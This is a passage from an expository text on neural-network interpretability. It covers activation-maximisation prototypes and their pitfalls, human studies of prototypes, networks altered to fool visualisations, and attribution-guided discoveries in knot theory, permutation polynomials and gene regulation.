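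| Weights of the model | Prototype with simple penalty | Prototype with Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.95, 0.95) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.9, 1) |

An analyst who knew $\Sigma$ exactly could undo its effect and recover the weights, but there is no comparable formula for removing the effect of a deep generator. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) write in *VITAL* that a key drawback of generative priors is that nobody can tell which parts of the image come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

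The same formula gives a more welcome result for suppressor variables. In the example with two instruments, the best predictor is $x_1 - x_2$, so $w = (1, -1)$. If the signal and the noise both have variance 1, then

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The suppressor no longer appears in the prototype, which is what the instruments record when the signal is +1 and there is no noise. This is a fair picture of a positive signal. The simple penalty returns (1, −1), which could only occur if the signal were 2, a value it never takes.

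The prototype that copies the weights, $w$, shows how the model computes its output, including how it uses the second instrument to remove noise. The other prototype, $\Sigma w$, is the covariance remedy from the previous section. It shows how the inputs vary in the data when the output is high, so a scientist needs it to see what a positive signal looks like. An engineer who wants to know whether the model would still work without the second instrument needs $w$, because the prototype (1, 0) would wrongly suggest that the instrument could be removed.

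### Units with several preferred inputs

A linear model has a single prototype, but many units respond to more than one kind of input. For example, if $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the objective with the simple penalty has two equally high peaks, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a search finds whichever is closer to its start. Someone who saw only (1, 0) would think that the unit ignores the second input. Averaging the prototypes doesn't help, since their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) produces only half the response of either.

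The simplest precaution is to run the search from many starting points. Analysts can also optimise several inputs together and add a term that rewards differences between them. In the example, even a small reward makes the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) score higher than two copies of (1, 0). The reward has to stay small, because a large one pushes the inputs apart in directions that have no effect on the unit, so the variety reflects the reward rather than the unit.

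An analyst who does several runs also has to decide which prototypes to show. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts activity in regions of the human brain. For the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, repeated runs all gave face-like images, but the image with the highest predicted activity was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends choosing representative images by looking through a set of runs. That is reasonable when the region's function is already known, but with an unknown unit people may pick the image that fits what they expect to find, so publishing the whole set is safer.

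### Testing prototypes on people

If prototypes explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict its responses to new inputs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on Inception V1, an image network trained on labelled photographs, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In their first experiment, ten participants saw reference images that produced very strong or very weak responses in one feature map, a group of units that apply the same filter across the image. The participants then saw two new photographs, one that produced a very strong response and one that produced a very weak one, and chose the one they thought produced the strong response.

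With synthetic images from a popular version of activation maximisation, participants chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With real photographs as references, intended only as a baseline, they chose correctly 92% of the time, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, at 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, the figures fell to about 65% and 73%. Familiarity with such networks made no significant difference, and neither did using feature maps hand-picked because they looked easy to interpret.

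One objection is that real photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the test also uses real photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good reply for most scientific uses, but the test has another weakness. Its two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation, so participants could choose correctly by recognising anything that tends to accompany the preferred feature. Photographs of dogs, for example, don't help anyone decide whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face. Supporters of synthetic images had claimed that these images were especially good at separating such features.

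Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test for that claim. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch reduced the response as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher response. The study recruited 323 people online and gave each person one of five kinds of reference:

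| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66–67% |

All the references helped a little, and the synthetic images had no significant advantage over the others. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible scored 63% without any references. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. The square patches limited how precisely the test could isolate a feature. Results also varied widely between units, so some may be much easier to explain than these averages suggest.

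*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) repeated the comparison between synthetic and natural references on a range of networks. Photographs were more helpful for every one, so their advantage is not limited to Inception V1. One of these networks was trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations to an image that mislead a network. Synthetic images were significantly more helpful for this network than for the ordinary version of the same design, so the way a network is trained affects how readable its prototypes are.

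### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether the prototypes could be completely wrong. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose prototype is a doughnut. The unit relies on a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, and it passes on the response of an existing feather unit for photographs and of a doughnut unit for synthetic images. A search that starts from noise never produces an image that the classifier labels as a photograph, so it follows the doughnut unit's gradient throughout. They used this circuit to rearrange the prototypes of the whole last layer of Inception V1, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

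Their second method needs no classifier. They added units that stay inactive unless a response exceeds the highest level that natural images produce. Synthetic images usually drive units far above that level, so the added units determine the image that the search produces. In another network, ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units in one layer nearly identical prototypes without changing the network's accuracy.

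Scientists who train their own networks have little reason to fear sabotage, but the second method exploits a gap that ordinary networks also have. A prototype often produces a much stronger response than any real input does, and training does little to determine how the network behaves at that level. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* similarly describes its own images as extremes beyond the natural range.

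Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unaltered Inception V1. They recorded which units were active in each layer for photographs of a class and for the prototype of that class. They scaled the similarity between the two patterns so that 1 is the level for two photographs from the same class and 0 is the level for photographs from different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In most layers, the network therefore processed the cat prototype differently from photographs of cats, even though it gave the prototype a high "cat" score. They tested only one version of the method and only units in the last layer.

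They also proved limits on what anyone can infer from extremes alone. Suppose an analyst knows where a unit's response is highest and lowest, and what the response is at both places. The proofs ask whether this is enough to predict the response to other inputs, or at least to tell whether it lies nearer the maximum or the minimum. Consider two inputs that range from 0 to 1, and two models:

$$f = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad f' = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2.$$

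Two functions can both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1), yet give 0.9 and 0.1 respectively at (1, 0). Knowing a function's extremes is therefore not generally enough to predict its other values. This is true of neural networks in general, and also of functions that only rise and of convex functions. The extremes are enough for a constant or for a straight line in one variable. If the analyst knows that the response can change only slowly, a rough prediction becomes possible.

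The theorem covers searches inside fixed limits and without a penalty, which always end in a corner. It is therefore consistent with the linear example above, where a search with the simple penalty returned the weights exactly. The penalised search recovers more only because the analyst already knows that the model is linear. For a network of unknown shape, a single peak does not determine the rest of the function, with or without a penalty.

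The theorem is also consistent with the 82% in the first prediction test. It rules out a guarantee for every possible network, whereas the participants saw one trained network and photographs chosen from its extremes. Prototypes can therefore be useful on average but still mislead about a particular unit, and the picture alone doesn't show whether it is misleading. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using prototypes to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside real examples.

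### Matching real data instead of maximising

More recent methods address part of this criticism by no longer maximising activation. Görgün and colleagues look for an image that produces a pattern of activity in the network's intermediate layers similar to that produced by real reference images. They use photographs of a class as the references for that class, and the pieces of photographs that most activate an inner unit as the references for that unit.

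They compared the new method with an earlier one, MACO, on ResNet-50. MACO fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its typical value in photographs and optimises only how the frequencies line up. The network assigned just 29% of MACO's images to the class they were meant to represent, compared with 99.9% of the new method's. MACO's figure was low because a search that raises the score of one class does nothing to keep the others down. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 67% of the new images, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. In a study, 58 people also rated the new images higher and described them in words closer to the true class.

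Much of this improvement may come from the reference photographs. Like the Gaussian prior, they can add things to the picture that appear alongside the preferred feature but don't affect the unit, such as the grass behind a bird. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each internal feature by its relevance to the unit. The relevance scores come from an attribution method, so the picture is only as reliable as that method.

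Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that looking for any single best image is a mistake. They show that a penalty always acts as a hidden prior and that the most probable input can be unlike any typical one. A Gaussian with 10,000 independent inputs of variance 1 illustrates this. Its most probable point is all zeros, yet nearly every random draw lies at a distance of about 100 from that point. They propose drawing many samples from

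$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $s(x)$ is the unit's response and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour high responses. Of all the distributions that reach a given average response, this one stays closest to the natural distribution $p(x)$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Collecting real examples above a threshold has a bias of its own, because when strong responses are rare, most of the examples lie only just above it.

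In the linear example with $\beta = 1$, the samples scatter around $\Sigma w$ with the same covariance as the data. When $w = (1, 0)$, the second input therefore still looks important on average. But for any given value of the first input, the second varies exactly as it does in the data. An analyst with many samples, rather than a handful, could use this to discover that the model ignores the second input.

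Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on 100 features from DINOv3, a large image network. They obtained the features with a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as many features, few of them active at once. To avoid comparing extremes, they tuned each method so that its images produced about the same response as the strongest real photographs. Four people, without knowing which method had produced which images, rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning, from 1 to 4. The samples averaged 2.92 and MACO's images 1.92. Two AI models also scored the samples higher when rating the same images. The study was small and did not include sets of real photographs. It measured how clear the images seemed, which is a weaker test than predicting what a unit will do.

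Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior built from natural images may miss evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural. For scientific data that nobody can read directly, they suggest placing the prior on a more understandable representation. Their example is geophysics, where researchers use recordings at the surface to map the speed of seismic waves underground. The prior would describe plausible maps instead of plausible recordings, and the prototype would be a map that a geologist could inspect.

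## Knots and permutation groups, where attribution led to theorems

Mathematics is a good place to see how useful attributions are, because mathematicians can prove or refute a hypothesis outright, wherever it came from. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes joint work by machine-learning researchers at DeepMind and mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney on two problems, one about knots and one about permutations.

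The mathematicians used the same procedure for knots and permutation groups. They start by suspecting that one property of an object determines another, and train a network to predict the second from the first. If the network beats chance on new examples, they use sensitivity analysis to see which inputs matter, then try to state a conjecture and prove it. If the network fails, they learn little, because the pattern may exist but be too complicated for that network.

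A network can also fail because of how the data are written down. Wagner (2023), in *Guiding Intuition with Saliency Analysis*, gives an example from the mathematician Joel Gibson. Every permutation has a left and a right "descent set", which are mirror versions of the same concept. A network given permutations of 50 numbers as plain lists quickly learned the right set but struggled with the left one. When the permutations were written as tables of zeros and ones, the network learned both easily.

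### Predicting the signature of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a knotted string with its ends glued together. Two knots are equivalent if one can be reshaped into the other without cutting it. An invariant is a quantity that is the same for equivalent knots, so two knots with different values cannot be equivalent.

Some invariants come from algebra, such as the signature, a whole number that contains important information about a knot. Others come from geometry. For most knots, the space around the loop has a natural hyperbolic geometry, a curved geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. The volume of that space and various lengths within it are invariants. Topologists knew of no link between this geometry and the signature, but Davies and colleagues suspected that there was one.

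The dataset combined about 1.7 million knots from an existing census, which covers all knots up to 16 crossings, with about a million random knots generated from diagrams with 80 crossings. Software computed the invariants of each knot. The network had three hidden layers of 300 units and treated each possible signature as a separate class. On unseen knots, it predicted the signature correctly 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%. It was never wrong by more than 2, and since signatures are always even, every mistake was a neighbouring value.

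To find out which geometric invariants mattered, Davies and colleagues computed a score for each input $i$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of knots and $L$ is the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The formula differs from the basic score $(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$ in two ways. It averages over the whole data set, so it gives one global ranking instead of a separate ranking for each knot. It also uses the slope of the loss instead of the slope of an output. For this network, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct signature, so

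$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| = \frac{1}{p}\left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

If $p$ has a slope of 0.1, a knot with $p = 0.9$ adds about 0.11 to the sum, while a knot with $p = 0.2$ adds 0.5. For equal slopes, the knots that the network predicts poorly therefore add more to the sum.

Because equally accurate networks can rely on different inputs, Davies and colleagues trained the network ten times, each with a different random start and split between training and test knots. Three quantities scored clearly higher than the rest.

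### From three quantities to the natural slope

All three quantities describe the cusp, the part of the space closest to the knot. A thin tube around the knot has a surface like that of a doughnut. Hyperbolic geometry gives this surface a flat shape, so it can be cut open and laid out as a parallelogram. One side, the meridional translation $\mu$, corresponds to a trip around the tube, and the other, the longitudinal translation $\lambda$, to a trip along the knot. The parallelogram can be rotated so that $\lambda$ is real while $\mu$ is complex, which gives three real numbers, $\lambda$ and the real and imaginary parts of $\mu$.

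A high gradient score does not prove that an input is enough to make the prediction, so Davies and colleagues trained a new network on these three numbers alone. It performed as well as the original.

The scores gave no indication of how the three numbers combine. The mathematicians worked that out themselves and arrived at a new quantity, which they called the natural slope:

$$\mathrm{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu).$$

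To see the natural slope geometrically, suppose someone starts on the meridian and walks straight across the flat surface at a right angle to it. When they return to the meridian, they have travelled one longitude minus some multiple $s$ of the meridian, or $\lambda - s\mu$, and $s$ is the natural slope. This path is at a right angle to $\mu$ exactly when $\lambda/\mu - s$ has no real part, so $s = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$. For example, if $\lambda = 20$ and $\mu = 1 + 2i$, then $\lambda/\mu = 4 - 8i$ and the natural slope is 4.

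When Davies and colleagues plotted the signature against the natural slope, the points lay close to a straight line, with the signature at about half the slope. A linear model that used only the slope was 78% accurate, the same as the original network. The slope therefore seems to contain all the information about the signature that the network had extracted. People can also state this linear relation as a conjecture and try to prove it.

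### A conjecture that failed on special braids

Their first conjecture was that there are constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K) + c_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature and vol is the volume. Several large data sets supported it, but it is false.

The mathematicians found the counterexamples by building knots intended to violate the conjectured inequality. They took braids of four, five or six strands, made each twist between neighbouring strands three to ten times in a row, repeated the pattern up to ten times and joined the ends. This gave about 36,000 knots, some of which violated the inequality. Such knots are rare in a random sample, so training on more random knots would probably not have exposed the problem. Davies and colleagues say that results from a network hold only for the distribution its examples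 came from.

The repaired version includes the injectivity radius, inj, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. They proved that there is a constant $c$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

Halving the injectivity radius multiplies the permitted gap by eight, which makes the bound loose enough to include the braids. In practice the radius rarely gets very small, so the bound is usually useful. Their data show that $c$ must be at least 0.23392, and they think 0.3 may be enough. They also proved a version that uses short closed paths instead of the injectivity radius. Both quantities were among the next most salient inputs in the original ranking, so the attribution may have helped them correct the conjecture as well as form it.

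The theorem is one of the first to connect the algebraic and geometric invariants of knots. Its proof does not rely on a network, so readers can accept the theorem without trusting the 78% figure or the gradient scores.

### Permutations and their polynomials

The second problem comes from representation theory, which uses linear algebra to study symmetry. The symmetric group $S_N$ consists of all the ways to rearrange $N$ objects. Swapping two objects at a time can turn one arrangement into another, and mathematicians call each swap a reflection. They draw a graph in which each arrangement is a node and each reflection is an arrow towards the arrangement with more pairs out of order. For three objects, the graph has 6 nodes and 9 arrows, and runs from 123 at the bottom to 321 at the top. A Bruhat interval is the part of such a graph between two chosen arrangements.

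Every such pair of arrangements also has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, such as $1 + q$. These polynomials describe the structure of the basic building blocks of symmetry in several important cases. In the 1980s, George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the polynomial depends only on the shape of the interval, a property called combinatorial invariance. If they are right, someone could work out the polynomial from the graph with all its labels erased. It is hard to build intuition for the conjecture from examples, because the largest interval for nine objects has 362,880 nodes.

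Davies and colleagues trained a graph network to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the unlabelled interval. In a graph network, each node repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. Here, each node started with only the number of arrows entering it and the number leaving it. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 98%, depending on the coefficient. The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the intervals, and accuracy rose to between 95.6% and 99% with a smaller graph suggested by earlier theoretical work.

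For attribution, they computed the gradient of the loss for each node $v$ of an interval $G$ and kept only the nodes with the largest values:

$$S_G = \left\{v \in G : \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\right| > C_k\right\}.$$

The threshold $C_k$ was the 99th percentile, so about one node in a hundred passed, and they called the result a salient subgraph. A list of nodes from a graph of thousands is hard for a person to interpret, so they restored the erased labels and counted which reflections appeared in the salient subgraphs.

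Extremal reflections, which involve the first or last of the $N$ objects, appeared more often than in the data as a whole, and simple reflections, which swap neighbours, appeared less often. Across ten retrainings, a difference this large for the extremal reflections would arise by chance about once in ten million times. It persisted with the threshold anywhere between the 95th and 99.5th percentiles. The effect appeared for the coefficients of $q^3$ and $q^4$, which are among the least understood.

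Mathematicians would have expected the difference between simple and other reflections to matter, because the definition of the polynomials depends on it. They had no such reason to expect an excess of extremal reflections. The labels were not in the network's input and cannot be recovered from the unlabelled graph, so the network could not have been using them directly.

The mathematicians looked for a reason and found that an interval splits naturally into two parts. One is a copy of an interval for $N - 1$ objects. The other is a hypercube generated by a set of extremal reflections. A hypercube is a graph shaped like the corners and edges of a cube, in any number of dimensions. They called this split a hypercube decomposition.

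### What they proved and what they conjectured

Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2022) published the full mathematics in *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*. They proved that every interval has a standard hypercube decomposition along its extremal reflections, and that a formula gives the interval's Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomial from the decomposition's two parts.

This does not settle combinatorial invariance, because an unlabelled graph may have many hypercube decompositions, and people need the labels to identify the standard one. The mathematicians therefore conjectured that the formula gives the right polynomial for every decomposition. If so, anyone could compute the polynomial from the unlabelled graph using any of its decompositions, and combinatorial invariance would follow. They found that the conjecture held for all of the roughly three million intervals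 for up to seven objects, and for more than 130,000 intervals of different shapes for eight and nine objects. These checks were direct computations, so they do not depend on what the network learned, but the knot conjecture had also passed large tests before it failed.

Other mathematicians have since used the idea. Barkley and Gaetz (2024), in *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals*, studied the formula for intervals that start from the original order of the objects. Mathematicians had already proved invariance for these intervals, and hypercube decompositions gave a new proof. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (May 2026) proved a related conjecture for the standard decompositions. If that conjecture held for all decompositions, invariance for permutations would follow.

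Progress also came by other routes. *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2026) proved that the shape of an interval determines the coefficient of $q$. This is enough to prove invariance for intervals up to length 6. An interval's length is the number of out-of-order pairs in its top arrangement minus the number in its bottom arrangement. Later work raised the limit to 12 for permutations. *PatternMiner* (2026), which uses a language model to direct the training and interpretation of small networks, then narrowed down where a counterexample of length 13 could be.

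### A claimed proof in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, announcing the collection in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the whole combinatorial invariance conjecture.

People who work on the problem describe its status differently. *PatternMiner* calls it a "resolution". Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026), in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, write only that the manuscript "claims to prove" the conjecture, and add that a stronger version, which breaks intervals into smaller pieces, remains open. Caselli and Marietti (2026), in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group*, developed an algorithm mainly because of the conjecture, but say their approach is of independent interest "regardless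 of the eventual status of the claimed proof".

It seems best to treat combinatorial invariance as only probably proved until specialists have checked the manuscript, given the record of the rest of the collection. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a proof assistant. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, though Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in mathematics at this level. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the repository's warning that some results without a formal check "could have issues".

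A correct proof of combinatorial invariance would not by itself establish the hypercube conjecture. Combinatorial invariance says that the shape of the interval determines the polynomial, and the hypercube conjecture adds that a particular formula computes the polynomial from any hypercube decomposition of the interval.

### Whether ordinary statistics would have been enough

The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote a sceptical review, *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), days after the 2021 paper appeared. He accepts the theorems and the description of how the researchers reached them, but objects to the importance that the paper and the press gave to the networks.

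Davis divides the knot work into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two of them: predicting the signature, and reducing the inputs to three. The mathematicians chose the invariants, thought of the slope, suspected the counterexamples and wrote the proof. The relation they found is also simple. With $\mu = a + bi$, it is

$$\sigma \approx \frac{\lambda a}{2(a^2 + b^2)}.$$

The network showed that $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$ predict the signature 78% of the time, but it did not produce this formula. Davis argues that deep learning is most useful for images and text, where thousands of inputs combine in complicated ways. This problem had about twelve inputs, three of which mattered, and nearly three million examples. He sees no reason to use a network with 200,000 parameters for that, and thinks conventional statistics or a support vector machine, an older machine-learning method, would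 have been more suitable.

He is probably right, but it depends on the statistical method. The mirror image of a knot has the opposite signature and the opposite value of $a$, while $\lambda$ and $b$ stay the same. In a sample where knots and their mirror images are equally common, the average signature is therefore zero for every value of $\lambda$. A table of correlations would show that the signature is correlated with $a$ but not with $\lambda$ or $b$, even though both affect the size of the signature. A statistician would have needed a method that allows for interactions. Such methods existed and would have been practical with so few inputs, but Davis did not run one on the data.

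A later analysis supports part of his argument. It used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a design based on a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from functions of one variable and addition. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, gives multiplication as an example:

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2.$$

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns a separate curve for each connection instead of applying one fixed function in every unit. People can plot these curves and often replace them with familiar functions, which turns the network into a formula. Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2024, applied it to the knot problem. Their network was about 82% accurate with only about 200 parameters, and cusp quantities again stood out as important inputs.

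So Davis was right that the problem did not need a large network. However, the small one was still a neural network, and its designers already knew which relation to look for. Their result shows that a simpler model can recover the relation, but not that someone using ordinary statistics would have found it first. Topologists had the data and the statistical methods for years and did not find it, perhaps because nobody had thought to look for a link between these invariants. If so, suspecting that a link existed mattered more than the choice of method.

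Davis's objection does not apply to the permutations, as he says himself. The intervals have an enormous number of inputs with a complex relation to the polynomial, and the mathematicians had not anticipated the excess of extremal reflections. He still has reservations, because the researchers designed the permutation network around known ways of computing the polynomials, and it worked much better once they had chosen a good subgraph for it. He would like to know how many other ways of presenting the intervals they tried, and how many of those worked. The paper does not give these numbers, so readers can't tell how much searching the network saved.

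He also rejects the phrase "guiding intuition". In his view, the mathematicians learned from the networks which features seemed important, and this helped them drop some conjectures and pursue others, but a mathematician's intuition is a sense of why something is true. That seems fair for the knots, where people worked out the geometric meaning of the slope entirely themselves. The distinction is less clear in the permutation work, since the mathematicians found the decomposition by trying to explain a pattern in the attributions.

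### Why opacity did little harm

Nobody knows in detail how either network computed its predictions. The philosopher Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that this need not matter. He relies on an old distinction between discovery, where a scientist comes up with an idea, and justification, where the scientist shows that it is true. A network's opacity is a problem if people have to believe a claim because the network produced it, but not if the network only helps mathematicians find a conjecture that they then prove.

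The knot theorem fits this argument well. The mathematicians' first conjecture came from the same network and the same scores, and they found it was false without looking inside the network. If the attribution had picked the wrong three quantities, the retrained network would have predicted poorly and they would have lost some time.

The argument applies to the theorem but not to the search that led to it. A misleading attribution can make researchers pursue a nonexistent pattern or miss a real one, and a proof can't reveal the conjectures they missed. The two successes also don't show how often the method fails, because researchers rarely publish searches that led nowhere. Davis similarly warns that artificial intelligence has a history of impressive results that nobody could repeat on a second task.

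Duede's argument also requires a way to settle the question without relying on the network. Mathematicians can use proof, and for small cases they can compute the exact answer. A biologist with a ranking of genes or molecules has to run laboratory tests, each of which costs money, and a negative result may mean only that the experiment went wrong.

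## Gene regulation and antibiotics, where attributions were tested in the laboratory

Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same DNA, yet a nerve cell and a muscle cell use different genes. Much of this difference comes from enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch on a gene in particular types of cell. Proteins called transcription factors bind to motifs, which are short patterns of DNA letters within an enhancer. Biologists have catalogued many motifs but know much less about how they must be arranged for an enhancer to work.

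A network that predicts binding or activity from DNA may have learned some of the rules of gene regulation. If attributions suggest such a rule, biologists can test it by editing the DNA of living cells and measuring the effect.

### Changing one letter at a time

In silico mutagenesis ("in silico" means "in a computer") is sensitivity analysis with whole letters instead of small changes. The analyst replaces each letter of a sequence $x$ with each of the three alternatives, runs the network every time and records the change in its prediction:

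$$\Delta_{l,a} = f(x_{l \to a}) - f(x).$$

Here $x_{l \to a}$ is the same sequence with the letter $a$ at position $l$.

Suppose a network predicts how strongly a protein binds to the sequence CTGACG and gives it a score of 0.80. The numbers in this example are invented. The table lists the network's prediction after each replacement:

| Position | Original letter | A | C | G | T | Average change |
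|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.79 | – | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| 2 | T | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – | −0.50 |
| 3 | G | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | 0.15 | −0.65 |
| 4 | A | – | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| 5 | C | 0.78 | – | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| 6 | G | 0.92 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | +0.04 |

Any substitution at position 2, 3 or 4 sharply lowers the predicted binding, so the network relies on the motif TGA. Analysts keep the full table as well as the averages because the small average in the last row almost hides the fact that replacing the final G with an A would strengthen the predicted binding.

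The method runs the model three times per letter, or 3,000 times for a sequence of 1,000 letters. Its main weakness is that it changes only one letter at a time. If a sequence contains two copies of a motif and either is enough for full binding, no single replacement will lower the prediction, and the map will be blank. Testing every pair of changes would reveal the two copies, but a 1,000-letter sequence has almost 4.5 million such pairs. *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* gives this combinatorial explosion as the reason the method misses interactions between letters.

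### Gradients that point away from real DNA

The gradient takes much less computation, since it needs only one backward pass, but it has a fault that comes from one-hot encoding, the way people write DNA for a network. This encoding turns each letter into four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others, so A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0).

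The four numbers at a position always add up to 1, but the gradient is computed as if they could vary independently. It therefore includes a component for raising all four together, which no change to a DNA sequence could do. The training data contain no such inputs, so the network's slope in that direction is largely arbitrary. Good accuracy on test sequences doesn't rule the problem out, since their numbers also add up to 1.

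Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this component with a short calculation. The direction in which all four numbers rise equally is $n = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 1, 1)$. The part of the gradient $G$ that lies along it is

$$(G \cdot n)\,n = (\mu, \mu, \mu, \mu), \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{4}(G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T).$$

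To correct the gradient, the analyst subtracts the average of the four slopes from each of them.

For example, if two positions both hold an A and have slopes of (5, 5, 5, 5) and (5, 3, 2, 2), a map of the slopes for the letters present would give both a score of 5. After correction, the slopes are (0, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, −1, −1). Zeros are right for the first position because swapping A for any other letter lowers one input number and raises another, and the two effects cancel. At the second position, the original slopes predict that swapping A for C changes the output by 3 − 5 = −2, and the corrected slopes predict the same change, 0 − 2 = −2. The correction leaves the predicted effect of every substitution unchanged.

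The problem is common. Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient and the directions that real sequences allow. The angle exceeded 30 degrees at about 20–40% of positions and 60 degrees at about 5–15%. On artificial sequences with planted motifs, the correction consistently made the maps more accurate. They recommend always using it, though they warn that it removes only this kind of noise. The correction is unnecessary for in silico mutagenesis, because every altered sequence is possible DNA.

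### BPNet and the spacing of Nanog sites

Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, followed their attributions with a laboratory test. They studied Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, four transcription factors active in mouse embryonic stem cells. They used ChIP-nexus, a technique that records, to the nearest letter, where a protein binds to DNA. They then trained a network, BPNet, on about 148,000 regions of the genome to predict these records from 1,000 letters of sequence.

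On chromosomes left out of training, BPNet predicted the positions of strong binding about as well as a repeat experiment did. It was much worse at predicting the total binding in a region. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the measured totals, compared with 0.94 between repeat experiments. The team had expected this, because the total may also depend on how the cell packs its DNA.

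They scored each letter with DeepLIFT, which, like integrated gradients, takes the difference between the model's output for a sequence and its output for a reference input, and divides it among the letters. Another program collected the high-scoring stretches, aligned similar ones and averaged them. This produced 51 patterns, 18 of them unusually long. Most of the long ones came from retrotransposons, virus-like pieces of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome.

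The attribution scores were particularly useful for these long patterns because they picked out the short stretches that affected the predicted binding. Copies of a retrotransposon are nearly identical from end to end, so a table of letter frequencies makes every letter look important. Retrotransposons also accounted for 83% of the most common distances between motifs, so a biologist who looked only for frequent spacings would mostly have found ones produced by copying.

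To study spacing, the team ran experiments on the network itself. They put one motif into random DNA and recorded the height $h_A$ of the predicted binding peak. They then added a second motif at a distance $d$, recorded the new height $h_{AB}(d)$ and calculated the ratio

$$\frac{h_{AB}(d)}{h_A}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the network predicts that the second motif helps the protein bind at the first. A nearby Sox2 motif strengthened the predicted binding of Nanog, but a Nanog motif had no effect on the predicted binding of Sox2.

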